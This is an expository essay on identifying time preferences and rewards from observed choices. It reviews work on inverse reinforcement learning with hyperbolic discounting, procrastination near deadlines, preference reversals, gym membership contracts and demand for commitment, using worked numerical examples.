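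The gym problem shows how different these reward functions can be. The person is naive, discounts by 1/(1 + t), and makes softmax choices with α = 1. The first column of the table gives the utilities used earlier, and the other two columns give alternatives.

| | Original | Loan | Pleasant membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | 19 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −56 | −1.5 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 30 | 1 |
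| Going home from the gym | 0 | −40 | 0 |
| Going home without joining | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of buying minus going home, at the entrance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising minus going home, in the gym | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Undiscounted total: join and exercise | 13 | −7 | 0.5 |
| Undiscounted total: join, then go home | −1 | −21 | 1 |
| Undiscounted total: never join | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the loan column, buying a membership brings an extra reward of 20, and both actions in the gym bring 40 less. The person gives rewards at the next step half weight, so these changes cancel out when they decide at the entrance whether to join. Inside the gym, both actions lose the same amount, so the choice between them stays the same. In the last column, the person likes having a membership and gets little out of exercise. With all three reward functions, the person joins 73 per cent of the time and then exercises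 on 27 per cent of visits. But a patient planner would recommend joining and exercising with the first, never joining with the second, and joining without exercising with the third.

A sophisticated or resolute agent would also behave identically with the first two reward functions. With the third, a sophisticated agent would join more often than with the original, but changing the utility of buying to −1 would remove the difference.

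### When the ambiguity affects better planning

Skalse and Abate prove two theorems about inferring rewards from an agent with discount function d₁ and then using those rewards to plan with a different discount function, d₂. Both theorems apply to any combination of naive, sophisticated and resolute softmax planners.

Their Theorem 8 requires only that d₁ and d₂ differ at some delay short enough to occur, given the number of states. In some environment, every reward function R₁ then has an alternative R₂ that produces the same behaviour under d₁ but different behaviour under d₂. In this environment, the agent either stops at once or goes down a long chain of states. R₂ adds x to the reward for stopping and x/d₁(t) to the reward t steps down the chain. For example, if d₁(t) = 1/(1 + t), t = 9 and x = 1, R₂ adds 1 for stopping and 10 on the chain. This leaves the observed agent's choice unchanged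 but gives a patient planner a strong reason to take the chain.

Theorem 9 covers almost every environment that ends within a fixed number of steps. The agent's actions need only affect the chance of reaching at least one state other than the final one, but d₁ and d₂ must differ at a delay of one step. The proof uses the same kind of loan as the table, adding x when the agent enters a state and subtracting x/d₁(1) when it leaves.

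Under either theorem, if the planner discounts exponentially, making x large enough in one direction or the other changes which policy is best. In the gym problem, with γ = 0.95, joining and exercising is worth 10.9 under the original utilities. A loan of x reduces this by 0.9x, so any loan above about 12.1 makes staying at home better.

Some pairs of discount functions meet the condition of Skalse and Abate's Theorem 8 but not that of their Theorem 9. For example, an agent with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5 and an exponential discounter with γ = 0.4 both give the next step a weight of 0.4, but they give the step after it weights of 0.20 and 0.16 respectively. For this pair, Theorem 8 guarantees a harmful ambiguity in some environments, but Theorem 9's guarantee for nearly all environments does not apply.

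The theorems prove that a misleading reward function exists, but they do not show that an observer would find it plausible. Few people would believe that buying a gym membership is a delight followed by unavoidable misery. The idea that the membership is pleasant is much harder to dismiss.

Skalse and Abate do not fully describe the ambiguity for resolute agents, whose behaviour depends on how long ago they made their plan. This dependence can make their choices more informative than those of naive agents. Suppose an agent with the same hyperbolic weights chooses between a reward of a now and a reward of b one step later. If it has just made its plan, the log odds of taking a are a − b/2. If it made the plan two steps ago, they are a/3 − b/4. An observer who learns both log odds can solve for a and b, but a naive agent reveals only a − b/2, no matter how often it faces the choice.

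### What a normalisation does

Potential shaping leaves one free number for each state. The economists' normalisation fixes these numbers by setting the utility of one action in each state to zero. Abbring and colleagues therefore find exactly one utility function for each β and δ, whereas Skalse and Abate find a class of them for a known discount function. The normalisation picks one member of the class, and we cannot tell from choice data whether it is the right one.

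Applied mechanically to the gym example, the normalisation sets the utility of going home to zero at both decision points. It also sets the utility of the benefits to zero, because enjoying them is the person's only option at that stage. For the naive agent, the remaining utilities are 1 for buying a membership and −1 for exercising. These numbers reproduce the behaviour perfectly, but anyone who took them literally would conclude that exercise does the person no good.

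Some conclusions do not depend on the normalisation. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that a quantity can be identified without one if it is the same for every reward function that fits the choices. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) shows that in a standard model of consumer demand, market shares and the money value of changes in welfare do not depend on the normalisation, but levels of utility and percentage changes in welfare do. In the gym problem, the chance that the person joins is the same for every reward function that fits, but the best patient plan varies.

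### What an assistant would need to know

If the person discounts exponentially, all the reward functions related by shaping have the same best policy under the person's γ. An assistant that keeps this γ can therefore use any function in the class to find the best policy in the same environment and avoid the person's random mistakes, without knowing which function is correct.

This does not work for a time-inconsistent person. To remove the inconsistency, the assistant has to replace the person's discount function with an exponential one, and the reward functions that fit the person's choices may then lead to different plans. The problem remains if the assistant keeps the original discount function and holds the person to their first plan, because such a resolute planner would exercise under the first two reward functions in the table but not under the third.

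Observing more gym visits would not change the relative odds of the three reward functions, so an assistant that uses Bayes' rule would have to base its recommendation on its prior. If it instead chose the plan with the best worst case across the three, it would advise the person never to join, which gives a total utility of 0 under all of them. If the original utilities are correct, the person would forgo 13 by following this advice.

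Observing the person in other environments can help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an exponential discounter's behaviour under two different discount rates, or under sufficiently different transition probabilities, identifies the reward function up to a constant. Rawat and Rust report that inferred rewards can carry over to new environments even before the observer has fully identified them, if the known environments differ enough. Abbring and colleagues consider a person's willingness to restrict their own later choices more promising than exclusion restrictions for identifying present bias.

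At the gym, the assistant mainly needs to know how much the benefits are worth. Suppose the person could sometimes choose between getting the benefits immediately, without exercising, and going home for a utility of 0. The person would practically always take the benefits if their utility were 30, but only 73 per cent of the time if it were 1. A few dozen such choices would distinguish the pleasant membership from the original utilities, which no number of ordinary gym visits could do. These choices would not rule out the loan, because the benefits are worth 30 there too. To do that, the assistant would have to find out whether going home from the gym really has a utility of −40, for example by letting the person choose between going home from the gym and going home without having joined.

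## What deadlines and changed choices reveal

People often take finishing a task at the last minute or abandoning a plan as a sign of present bias, and researchers have sometimes done the same. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) mentions a study that classed people as procrastinators because they picked a health care plan close to the deadline.

A patient, consistent person may do both things too. In the example of the report due within four Saturdays, an observer could tell the biased agents from the unbiased one by knowing how burdensome writing would be each week. Usually the observer doesn't know the burden, and it varies from day to day.

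### Waiting for a better day

Filing a tax return is more of a nuisance in a busy week than on a free evening, so someone who is busy today may wait in the hope of a freer day. Economists call the value of keeping that chance open the option value of waiting. As the deadline approaches, fewer chances remain, so even a perfectly patient person tolerates more inconvenience and becomes more likely to file.

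Suppose an agent has two days to do a task, and missing the deadline brings a penalty of 10 on the third day. Each day is good with probability 1/2, middling with probability 1/4 and bad with probability 1/4. The agent learns what kind of day it is only when the day comes. In the table, δ = 1 for both agents.

| | Patient agent (β = 1) | Present-biased agent (β = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost on a good, middling or bad day | 2, 6 or 12 | 1, 3 or 12 |
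| Penalty, as it feels on day 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Expected cost of waiting, as it feels on day 1 | 5 | 1.875 |
| Acts on day 1 if the day is | good (50%) | good (50%) |
| Acts on day 2 if the day is | good or middling (75%) | good or middling (75%) |

On day 2, each agent acts if the task costs less than the penalty as the agent weighs it that day. On day 1, the patient agent expects waiting to cost 2/2 + 6/4 + 10/4 = 5, where the last term is the penalty it would take rather than act on a bad second day. It therefore acts at a cost of 2 but not at 6. The present-biased agent expects waiting to cost 1/2 + 3/4 + 10/4 = 3.75 and halves this to 1.875, so it acts at a cost of 1 but not at 3. This holds for both naive and sophisticated agents, because both expect to act on day 2 unless the day is bad.

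Both agents finish on day 1 half the time and miss the deadline one time in eight. An observer who sees only when they finish can never tell them apart.

Heidhues and Strack prove that this problem is general. They assume that the agent's payoff from doing the task, whether a cost or a benefit, comes from the same distribution in every period, and that the observer knows exactly how likely the agent is to act in each period if it has not yet acted. This probability never falls as the deadline approaches, whatever the agent's β, δ and degree of naivety.

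The converse also holds. For any sequence of probabilities between 0 and 1 that never falls, and any β and δ up to 1, some distribution of payoffs leads a sophisticated agent to produce exactly that sequence. The same is true of a fully naive agent if δ is below 1 and missing the deadline carries a penalty. A rush at the deadline is therefore compatible with any degree of present bias, including none.

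If the probability fell, say from 75 per cent on day 1 to 50 per cent on day 2, this would be evidence against the whole model, whatever the value of β. But the fall might only mean that the observer had pooled different people, because those who find the task easy finish first and the people left on day 2 are the slower ones.

The ambiguity in the previous section arose because average utilities could differ freely between periods, even though the observer knew the shape of the random part of utility. Here the distribution stays the same in every period, but the observer does not know its shape.

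Economists often assume a shape for the payoff distribution to estimate β. Heidhues and Strack show how much the estimate can depend on that assumption. In their example, a patient, time-consistent agent, whose true β is 1, has five periods to do a task, with payoffs drawn from a uniform distribution. The observer knows the mean and variance of the payoffs, the value of δ and the exact probability of acting in each period. The best-fitting β is 0.82 if the observer assumes a normal distribution, 0.76 with a logistic distribution (the shape that softmax choice implies) and 0.56 with an extreme value distribution. The normal distribution fits so closely that an observer with a real sample would have no reason to doubt it.

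In another of the paper's examples, two people each have 30 days to pay a parking fine. One is time-consistent and the other is sophisticated with β = 0.8, and their costs of paying follow slightly different distributions. On every day, their chances of paying differ by less than half a percentage point. If they haven't paid before the last day, each has a just over 73 per cent chance of paying then.

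### What it is worth to be rid of the task

It would help to know how much agents would pay to get rid of the task. Suppose that at the end of each day someone offers to take it over for a fee, and that each unit of money is worth one unit of utility. The patient agent in the table would pay up to 5 after day 1 and up to 10 after day 2. The present-biased agent would pay up to 1.875 and 5 at those times.

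An observer who knows that the penalty is 10 and δ is 1 can infer from the present-biased agent's second answer that β = 5/10. If the penalty is unknown, β remains uncertain, because a patient agent with a penalty of 5 and costs of 0.25, 2 and 12 would give the same two answers and act with the same probabilities.

With more periods, the observer can learn from how the answers change over time. A patient agent waits only if costs vary a lot, so the value it places on waiting drops quickly as it has fewer chances left to get a lower cost. A present-biased agent may put off a cost even when it has little hope of a lower one, so the value it places on waiting falls more slowly.

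Heidhues and Strack calculate how much such answers would narrow the range of β in their five-period example. Even an observer who knew that δ = 1 could say only that β was between 0.82 and 1.28. With 20 periods, an observer who knew δ could estimate β precisely, but one who didn't could not rule out a β of 0.84.

Heidhues and Strack prove that when payoffs come from the same distribution every period, even a sophisticated present-biased agent always prefers more time. Asking whether the agent would like an earlier deadline therefore does not help in this setting.

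### Why students finish late

Several explanations can also fit real progress records. Chebolu and Dayan sorted the progress of 173 psychology students into eight patterns, using records collected by Zhang and Ma. The students had a 16-week semester to take part in at least seven hours of experiments. Some finished early, some worked steadily, and others did most of the work in the middle of the semester or close to the deadline. One group worked at the beginning and the end, with a gap in between.

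Chebolu and Dayan then simulated students with different motives. In their first model, students discount exponentially and receive the reward at the end of the semester, however early they finish. Working early brings forward the effort but not the reward, so with a weekly discount factor of 0.9 the best plan is to work near the deadline. These students are time-consistent and finish late because they planned to. If they instead feel rewarded as soon as they complete the seven hours, they no longer delay.

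In the second model, students discount future effort more steeply than future rewards. Each discount function is exponential, but together they make the student inconsistent. Suppose a task takes 10 units of effort and brings a reward of 12 on completion, with weekly discount factors of 0.5 for effort and 0.9 for rewards. Doing it now is worth 2, while doing it in three weeks is worth 12 × 0.9³ − 10 × 0.5³ ≈ 7.5, the most of any date. A week later, the best date is again three weeks away. In one of Chebolu and Dayan's simulations, the student plans to start in week 2, decides in week 2 to wait until week 4, and keeps postponing until the semester is nearly over.

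The third model adds interesting experiments that rarely come up. Students who do not discount wait for one, and if none appears they have to do dull ones near the deadline. Students with a weekly discount factor of 0.9 take whatever is available and finish early. Impatience thus speeds up work in this model but delays it in the first. Zhang and Ma found that students who discounted more steeply generally procrastinated more, which suggests that waiting for interesting experiments was not the main cause of delay. Such waiting may still explain why some patient students finished late.

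All three models can produce a rush at the deadline. Chebolu and Dayan compared the simulated patterns with the real ones only qualitatively, so they cannot say how many students each model describes. They suggest experiments in which every task is equally boring and is rewarded immediately on completion. Delays in such an experiment would be better evidence of inconsistency, because the reward would not be delayed and participants would have no more interesting task to wait for.

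### Three ways for choices to differ

A revised plan seems to be stronger evidence than a late finish, because the observer sees both what the person intended and what she did. But her answers can differ for several reasons, and Halevy distinguishes three properties that are easy to confuse.

In his $100 experiment, each student said how large a later payment would make a one-week wait worthwhile. In week 0, students answered for a wait starting that day and for one starting in week 4. In week 4, they answered again for a wait starting that day.

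- **Stationarity** means that, on any one date, moving both payments further away by the same amount does not change the ranking. A student with stationary preferences gives the same two answers in week 0.
- **Time invariance** means that preferences do not depend on the calendar date. A student whose preferences are time-invariant asks as much to wait a week from today in week 4 as in week 0.
- **Time consistency** means that the student ranks the same dated payments in the same way on both dates. Her answer about weeks 4 and 5 does not change between week 0 and week 4.

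Each property requires two of the three answers to be equal, so any two properties imply the third. The amounts in the next table are illustrative. The last column gives the number of Halevy's 117 students with each combination of properties, whichever way their answers changed.

| Person | Week 0: today or in a week | Week 0: week 4 or week 5 | Week 4: today or in a week | Properties satisfied | Students |
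|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential discounter | $103 | $103 | $103 | All three | 41 |
| Present-biased | $106 | $102 | $106 | Time invariance | 12 |
| Short of cash in week 4 | $103 | $103 | $108 | Stationarity | 25 |
| Distrustful in week 0 | $106 | $102 | $102 | Time consistency | 15 |
| Distrustful, then short of cash | $106 | $102 | $108 | None | 24 |

The distrustful person reverses her preference in week 0. She doubts that next week's payment will arrive, but reasons that an experimenter who is still paying in week 4 will probably pay in week 5. When week 4 comes, she keeps to her plan. The person who runs short of cash does not reverse her preference in week 0 but later breaks her plan. An experiment that asks both questions on the same day would therefore misclassify both people.

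Hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting assume time invariance, so they can explain inconsistency only in people whose preferences are time-invariant but not stationary. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 12 had such preferences, and only three of those were more impatient about immediate payments, as present bias predicts. In a second experiment with 59 students, six had such preferences and five of them were present-biased. The numbers hardly change if Halevy ignores differences of a dollar.

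Lack of cash may explain many of the other changes. Twenty-five students took every immediate $100 on offer in week 0 or week 4, and 18 of them had become less patient by week 4. Those 18 were about half of all the students who became less patient.

### When tastes change at random

People also learn about their own tastes between making a plan and carrying it out. In a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about half of the subjects chose a healthy snack a week in advance. When they unexpectedly could choose again on the day, only about 20 per cent chose a healthy one. Economists often cite this as an example of a preference reversal.

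*Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows that time-consistent people could also choose a healthy snack in advance and later switch to an unhealthy one. Suppose that on 80 per cent of days a person prefers the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of utility. On the other 20 per cent she feels overfed and prefers the healthy one by 5 units. A week ahead, she doesn't know which kind of day it will be. The healthy snack's expected utility is higher by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2, so she chooses it. On the day, she switches to the unhealthy snack 80 per cent of the time.

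The same explanation works if she switches 99 per cent of the time, but her preference for the healthy snack on the remaining days must be more than 99 times as strong as her preference for the unhealthy one on the days she switches. It fails if she always switches, because if the unhealthy snack is better on every possible day, it is also better on average, and a consistent person with correct expectations would have chosen it in advance.

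Strack and Taubinsky prove that, in a large class of experiments, a person's choices refute time consistency only if she prefers one option to another in advance and always has the opposite preference on the day. The options in these experiments lie along a single dimension, such as hours of work, and on the day she likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. The observer knows how she ranks all the options in advance and the probability of each ranking on the day.

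An observer who knows only part of her ranking can also rule out consistency by finding a cycle in her preferences. Suppose that in advance she chooses fruit over a biscuit and a biscuit over cake, but on the day she always prefers cake to fruit. If she were consistent, the snack she preferred in each pair would have the higher expected utility. Fruit would then have a higher expected utility than a biscuit, a biscuit a higher one than cake, and cake a higher one than fruit, which is impossible.

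Strack and Taubinsky report that existing experiments do not show such patterns. Some consistent explanations may still be implausible, since the theorem allows rare and extremely strong changes of taste. An observer who has good reason to think tastes vary little could still treat frequent reversals as evidence of present bias, but that conclusion would depend on the observer's knowledge of tastes as well as on the choices.

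### Random impatience

An agent's patience may vary at random. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) models an agent that draws a new discount factor in each period. Such an agent can show the reversals usually attributed to hyperbolic discounting.

Suppose an agent weights tomorrow's utility by either 0.99 or 0.85, with equal probability each day. When it considers a choice a month away between $100 and $110 one day later, it uses the average weight of 0.92. The $110 is then worth 0.92 × 110 = $101.20 as of the earlier day, so the agent prefers to wait. When that day comes, there is a 50 per cent chance that the agent is impatient, values the $110 at $93.50 and takes the $100. On an impatient day, it makes both choices in the standard example, preferring $100 now to $110 tomorrow but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days.

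This agent is time-consistent because it would have agreed in advance to take the $100 if it turned out to be impatient and the $110 otherwise. It reverses its choice because it has learned something, as the person choosing a snack does. Halevy's test would count it as inconsistent, since the test compares only the answers and cannot show whether the agent learned anything between them.

Chatterjee and Garrett use random discounting to explain loans that offer good terms for early repayment and penalize delay. In earlier models, lenders offered these loans because naive borrowers expect to repay early and then don't. Chatterjee and Garrett find that lenders would offer similar loans to consistent borrowers, even those who know exactly how likely they are to be impatient. Their model includes, as a limiting case, the fully naive borrower, who is sure of being patient in the future but never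 is.

The two explanations lead to different conclusions about welfare. In the earlier models, people borrow too much and repay too late, judged by their long-run preferences. In the model with random discounting, they often consume too late instead. If their beliefs are correct, a regulator who knows no more than the lenders cannot make them better off.

### Dividing unpleasant work

People need not spend money when they receive it, which complicates experiments that use payments. Experiments on unpleasant work avoid this problem. In a 2015 study, Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger asked people in advance to divide work between two dates, then asked them again on the first date. Each decision had some chance of being the one that counted, so people had a reason to take both seriously. On average, their decisions about work were inconsistent over time, while similar decisions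 about money were consistent.

Strack and Taubinsky construct an example with figures roughly in line with this study. A person plans to do half of the work on the first date, but when it comes she does 45 per cent on average and leaves 55 per cent for later. Suppose the discomfort of an extra task rises in proportion to the amount of work already done that day. A 45 to 55 split then implies a weight on later discomfort of 45/55 ≈ 0.82, which is an estimate of β. If the discomfort rises with the square of that amount, the estimate is 0.82² ≈ 0.67.

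These estimates assume that how tiring the work is varies in the same way on both dates, and that people learn how tiring it will be on either date only when the first arrives. Under a different assumption, a consistent person can look present-biased. Suppose she knows how tiring the first session will be, but learns only on the day of that session whether the later one will be half or one and a half times as tiring, which are equally likely. In advance, she plans to divide the work equally. If the discomfort of each extra unit of work rises in proportion to the work already done, she does a third of the work in the first session when the later one will be easy and 60 per cent when it will be hard. On average she does about 47 per cent in the first session, less than the half she planned, even though she has no present bias.

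Strack and Taubinsky fit their example exactly under a range of assumptions about what people learn and when. The implied β ranges from 0.15 to 8.17, and a value above 1 means extra weight on the future. The most extreme values come from assuming that conditions on the first date help predict those on the second. If conditions on the two dates are unrelated, β still ranges from 0.41 to 1.11. Augenblick and colleagues had considered one kind of uncertainty, which affects both dates equally, and found that it would lead them to moderately underestimate present bias.

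Halevy raises other doubts about the contrast between effort and money. Subjects made their first decisions about effort in a laboratory and the later ones online, so their surroundings changed along with the date. The probability that a decision would count also differed between the two dates. In a replication that removed this difference, the gap between advance and later decisions about effort was significant only when postponing work meant doing considerably more of it.

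There is also some evidence of present bias for money. *How Soon is Now?* reports estimates of β between 0.902 and 0.924, but only when people received the same-day payment immediately after the experiment. An experiment that pays people later in the day may therefore miss the effect.

### Pricing the options

Strack and Taubinsky suggest measuring choices against something whose value to the person does not change between the two dates, such as money in the distant future. Suppose the person choosing a snack can pay for the one she prefers with this money, and each unit of it is worth one unit of utility. In advance, she would pay up to 0.2 units for the healthy snack. On the day, if she is consistent, she would pay up to 1 unit for the unhealthy snack 80 per cent of the time and up to 5 units for the healthy one 20 per cent of the time. This averages 0.2 units in favour of the healthy snack,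 the same as her advance answer.

If she has β = 0.8, her advance answer is still 0.2, because the snack and the money are both in the future. On the day, only the money is still in the future, so she will give up more of it. Her answers become 1.25 and 6.25 units, which average 0.25 in favour of the healthy snack. The observer can then estimate β as 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, however much her taste for the snacks varies.

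This works only if the value of the distant money is stable. Strack and Taubinsky show that if it also varies at random, β may lie anywhere between the lowest and highest estimates the observer would get from each day's answer separately.

### How stable measured patience is

Repeated measurements suggest that people's patience changes considerably. Strack and Taubinsky find that in recent experiments, lasting differences between people explain only a small fraction of the variation in how they revise their choices. If each person's β were fixed and little else affected their choices, each person would revise by a similar amount every time.

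*Remote Experiments in Trust and Time* (Wiegand, 2026) describes a 12-week study by Wiegand, Michael Kuhn and Steven Holloway that measured students' patience every two weeks. The students chose between tickets for an earlier draw and tickets for a later one, each with a $300 prize. Of the 153 who completed the first survey, 79 completed all seven.

A standard quasi-hyperbolic model fitted to the choices of these 79 students gives β = 0.97, and 89 per cent of them have an individual estimate below 1, which looks like weak but widespread present bias. But when Wiegand compares only choices made on the same day, the students are not significantly less patient about immediate draws than about draws two weeks away. The difference appears when he compares choices made on different days about the same draws.

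The students became less patient over the 12 weeks. At the start, they valued a ticket for a draw two weeks away at 0.969 of a ticket for an immediate draw. By week 12, this had fallen to 0.941. These changes in patience account for 72 per cent of the inconsistency in the study. Wiegand also sorts sets of three related choices by which of Halevy's properties they satisfy. Hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic models predict sets that satisfy time invariance but none of the others, and only about 6 per cent of the sets fit that pattern.

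Of the 79 students, 47 became less patient and 25 became more patient. Wiegand finds no sign that the students who dropped out differed in patience from those who stayed. He does not expect patience to keep falling over longer periods, and suggests that the trend was either specific to these students and months or a result of answering the same kind of question so often.

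## What predictions, commitments and errors add

Varying tastes, drifting patience and present bias can all lead someone to abandon a plan, so it helps to know whether she expected to abandon it. In the quasi-hyperbolic model, her ordinary choices depend on both her true β and β̂, the β she expects her later selves to have. A forecast of her own behaviour is more direct evidence of β̂. It is also more direct evidence if she pays to remove one of her future options, since someone who expects to keep to her plan seems to have no reason to pay.

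### Predicting one's own work

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, followed 100 participants for seven weeks. They chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on a later date. The participants also predicted how many they would choose when the day came.

Varying the wage lets researchers estimate β without knowing in advance how unpleasant the work is. Suppose the pay always arrives later than the work and δ is 1. When someone chooses in advance, the effort and the pay are both in the future, so β affects them equally. She adds tasks until the discomfort of one more equals the wage. On the day of the work, only the pay is still in the future, so she stops when the discomfort of one more task equals β times the wage. If she will do as many tasks today for $1 each as she would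 choose for next week at 83 cents each, her β is 0.83. Her prediction of how much she will work on the day gives β̂ in the same way. If she predicts that she will do as many tasks for $1 each as she would choose in advance at 97 cents each, β̂ is 0.97.

Participants chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which gave an estimated β of 0.83. They largely failed to predict this difference. Augenblick and Rabin's individual estimates imply that participants understood only 9 to 18 per cent of their present bias. With a β of 0.83, that puts β̂ at about 0.97 or 0.98, close to full naivety.

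Wrong predictions can have other causes. Augenblick and Rabin also found signs of projection bias, a tendency to expect one's future tastes to resemble one's present ones. Someone who makes a prediction while fresh may overestimate how much she will do when tired, even without present bias.

The calculation also assumes that people have the same present bias for money as for effort, and the same beliefs about it. When someone predicts a choice about immediate work for later pay, she imagines a future self who discounts only the pay, so her prediction depends on how impatient she expects to be about money. Cerrone (2026) avoids this assumption with a three-day experiment in which all payments came on the third day, so that pay was sometimes immediate too. Participants chose 14 per cent fewer tasks when the work was immediate, and predicted that they would choose 10 per cent fewer. For effort,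 estimates ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 for β and from 0.80 to 0.88 for β̂. For money, β was close to 1.

These participants foresaw about 70 per cent of the drop in work, far more than Augenblick and Rabin's did. The assumption about money doesn't explain the difference, because imposing it on the three-day data makes people look even more self-aware. People may find it easier to predict their behaviour over three days than over seven weeks. The three-day estimates also come from only the 80 people left after excluding those with the least consistent answers, and the gap between the predicted and actual drops was not statistically significant. Both experiments suggest that people are partly aware of their present bias, but the estimates of how aware they are differ widely.

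### What gym members expected

People also reveal their expectations when they choose a contract. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, studied 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. At two of the clubs, an unsubsidised monthly membership cost $70 to $85 and renewed automatically, while a pass for ten visits cost $100. Since each visit with the pass cost $10, the membership saved money only for people who went at least seven or eight times a month.

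In their first six months, unsubsidised monthly members paid an average of $75.26 a month and went 4.36 times, or $17.27 a visit. Eighty per cent of them would have paid less for the same visits with passes. Over a whole membership, the average loss was $614 out of $1,423 spent.

DellaVigna and Malmendier also asked 48 gym users in a shopping mall how often they expected to go in the next month. On average they expected 9.5 visits, while average attendance at the clubs was 4.17. When asked to suppose they would go five times a month, 30 of the 48 preferred the ten-visit pass. The forecasts and the attendance figures come from different groups, but the gap between them is consistent with the contracts that members chose. An observer who saw only the contracts and assumed accurate forecasts would conclude that members exercised about twice a week.

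Overpaying does not by itself show naivety, because a sophisticated person may want a membership to make each visit free. Suppose a visit takes effort worth $20 and brings later benefits worth $40, and β is 0.7. On the day, the benefits feel worth $28, so she goes if the visit is free but stays at home if it costs $10. In advance, she values a visit at $40 − $20 = $20, so she would rather pay $17 a visit through a membership than hold a pass she would not use.

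Late cancellation is better evidence of naivety. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a monthly member's last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of $187. One in five members let at least four months pass. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate how long different agents would delay if switching to passes saved $1 a day and cancelling took effort worth about $15, varying slightly from day to day. A sophisticated agent with β = 0.8 cancels after five days on average, and even one with β = 0.5 takes less than 15. A naive agent with β = 0.7 takes over 60 days, because it keeps expecting to cancel soon. The same β also gives about the right share of delays longer than four months. But if the effort varied much more, there would soon be a day when cancelling was easy, and the naive agent would cancel too early to fit the data.

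DellaVigna and Malmendier examine several other explanations. Members may dislike paying for each visit, or enjoy belonging to a gym. Either would explain the overpayment and the late cancellations, but not why monthly members were 17 per cent more likely than annual members to remain enrolled after the first year. Annual memberships lapsed unless people renewed them, and monthly members had paid extra for the freedom to leave. Forgetfulness explains the late cancellations but not the overpayment or the optimistic forecasts. Risk aversion is an implausible explanation when the sums are so small.

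Pressure from sales staff could explain most of the findings, but not the survey forecasts. Ignorance of the pay-per-visit option is a less likely explanation. One health insurer told its members they could choose between a discounted membership and paying $6 a visit, and those who took the monthly membership still paid an average of $10.31 a visit.

The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that people overestimate how efficient they will be, both at getting to the gym and at cancelling contracts. DellaVigna and Malmendier note that this would produce the same behaviour without a self-control problem. Their data are therefore stronger evidence that people mispredict their behaviour than that present bias is the reason they do.

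### The argument from commitment

If someone pays to restrict her own later choices, that seems to be evidence of a self-control problem that she knows about. The argument has four steps:

1. A person with consistent preferences who judges her options correctly cannot gain from losing one of them, unless the restriction brings some other benefit.
2. Someone who pays for a restriction with no other benefit therefore expects to choose the forbidden option later, against her present wishes.
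3. Unless she expects to choose it by mistake, her present and later preferences conflict.
4. She therefore believes that she is time-inconsistent. In the quasi-hyperbolic model, β̂ is below 1.

The argument establishes what she believes about her later selves. To conclude that β is also below 1, an observer must assume that she isn't too pessimistic about herself.

The condition about other benefits excludes many real products. *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (Laibson, 2015) gives the examples of a savings plan that defers tax and an account that gives someone an advantage over a spouse, either of which a patient person might want.

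When the conditions hold, the amount a person would pay for a commitment can reveal utilities that can't be inferred from ordinary choices. In the hypothetical gym problem, a sophisticated person with the original utilities would pay up to 1 unit to make it impossible to go home without exercising, whereas one who got little out of exercise would pay nothing.

The reverse inference, that someone who does not commit has no present bias, is much weaker. Laibson reports that usually only a minority of experimental subjects restrict themselves and that they rarely pay much to do so. Few businesses sell pure commitment. A fully naive person has no reason to buy it, and Laibson shows that a sophisticated person may not want it either.

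In his model, an agent has to do a task once and loses L for every day it remains undone. The effort required varies randomly from day to day, and the agent learns each day's effort only when that day comes. Before the first day, the agent can commit to doing the task on that day or leave its later selves free to choose when to do it. Committing prevents delay, but the agent may have to do the task on a day when the effort is high.

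In Laibson's main example, β is 0.7, the daily loss L is $5, and the effort is equally likely to cost any amount from $0 to $40. A sophisticated agent that keeps its freedom waits until the effort costs less than about $14.70, and its expected total cost, including the daily losses, is about $16. Committing to act on the first day would raise the expected cost to $20, so it does not commit. An agent without present bias would act whenever the effort cost less than $20, with an expected total cost of $15, so the bias costs the sophisticated agent only about $1.

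With a larger L, procrastination costs more and the agent may want to bind itself. In this example, it wants to when L is between about $11 and about $37. Above that range, it would act on the first day anyway. Within the range, binding itself never saves more than about $2, so a fee or inconvenience worth $5 always deters it. A partially naive agent that believes its β is 0.85 expects to save less than 50 cents. Laibson concludes that demand for commitment is a special case, though people may accept commitments that are free or nearly free.

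People may also accept commitments that don't benefit them. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered gym members contracts to exercise more and contracts to exercise less. About half of those who accepted a contract for more exercise also accepted one for less. Someone who fears going to the gym too rarely has no reason to penalise herself for going often, so self-control is unlikely to explain both decisions.

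This result casts doubt on the first step of the argument, which assumes that people judge the offer correctly. If 30 per cent of people would accept any such contract through confusion or a wish to please, an experiment that offered only contracts for more exercise would appear to show that 30 per cent wanted commitment. Carrera and colleagues also found that making people more aware of their time inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts. If demand had come mainly from awareness of a self-control problem, it should usually have risen.

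Commitment is still informative when someone accepts a restriction in one direction, refuses the opposite one and repeatedly pays for her choice, because random error rarely produces that pattern. The direction of the restriction shows how she expects to depart from her present wishes, and the price she pays is a lower bound on the loss she expects from doing so. Since the price depends on β̂, her belief about her future present bias, it does not reveal how strong that bias actually is.

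### The hyperbolic pattern without delay

So far, the discount function has represented how much an agent cares about future utility. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, argue that for money, much of the function's hyperbolic shape comes from errors in calculation. They asked people what earlier payment was as good as, for example, $50 in 12 months. They also asked what immediate payment was as good as $50 "shrunk" 12 times, by 4 per cent each time. The second question involves no delay, because people received any earnings from it immediately. It has a correct answer, $50 × 0.96¹² = $30.64, and people who gave a different answer risked losing money.

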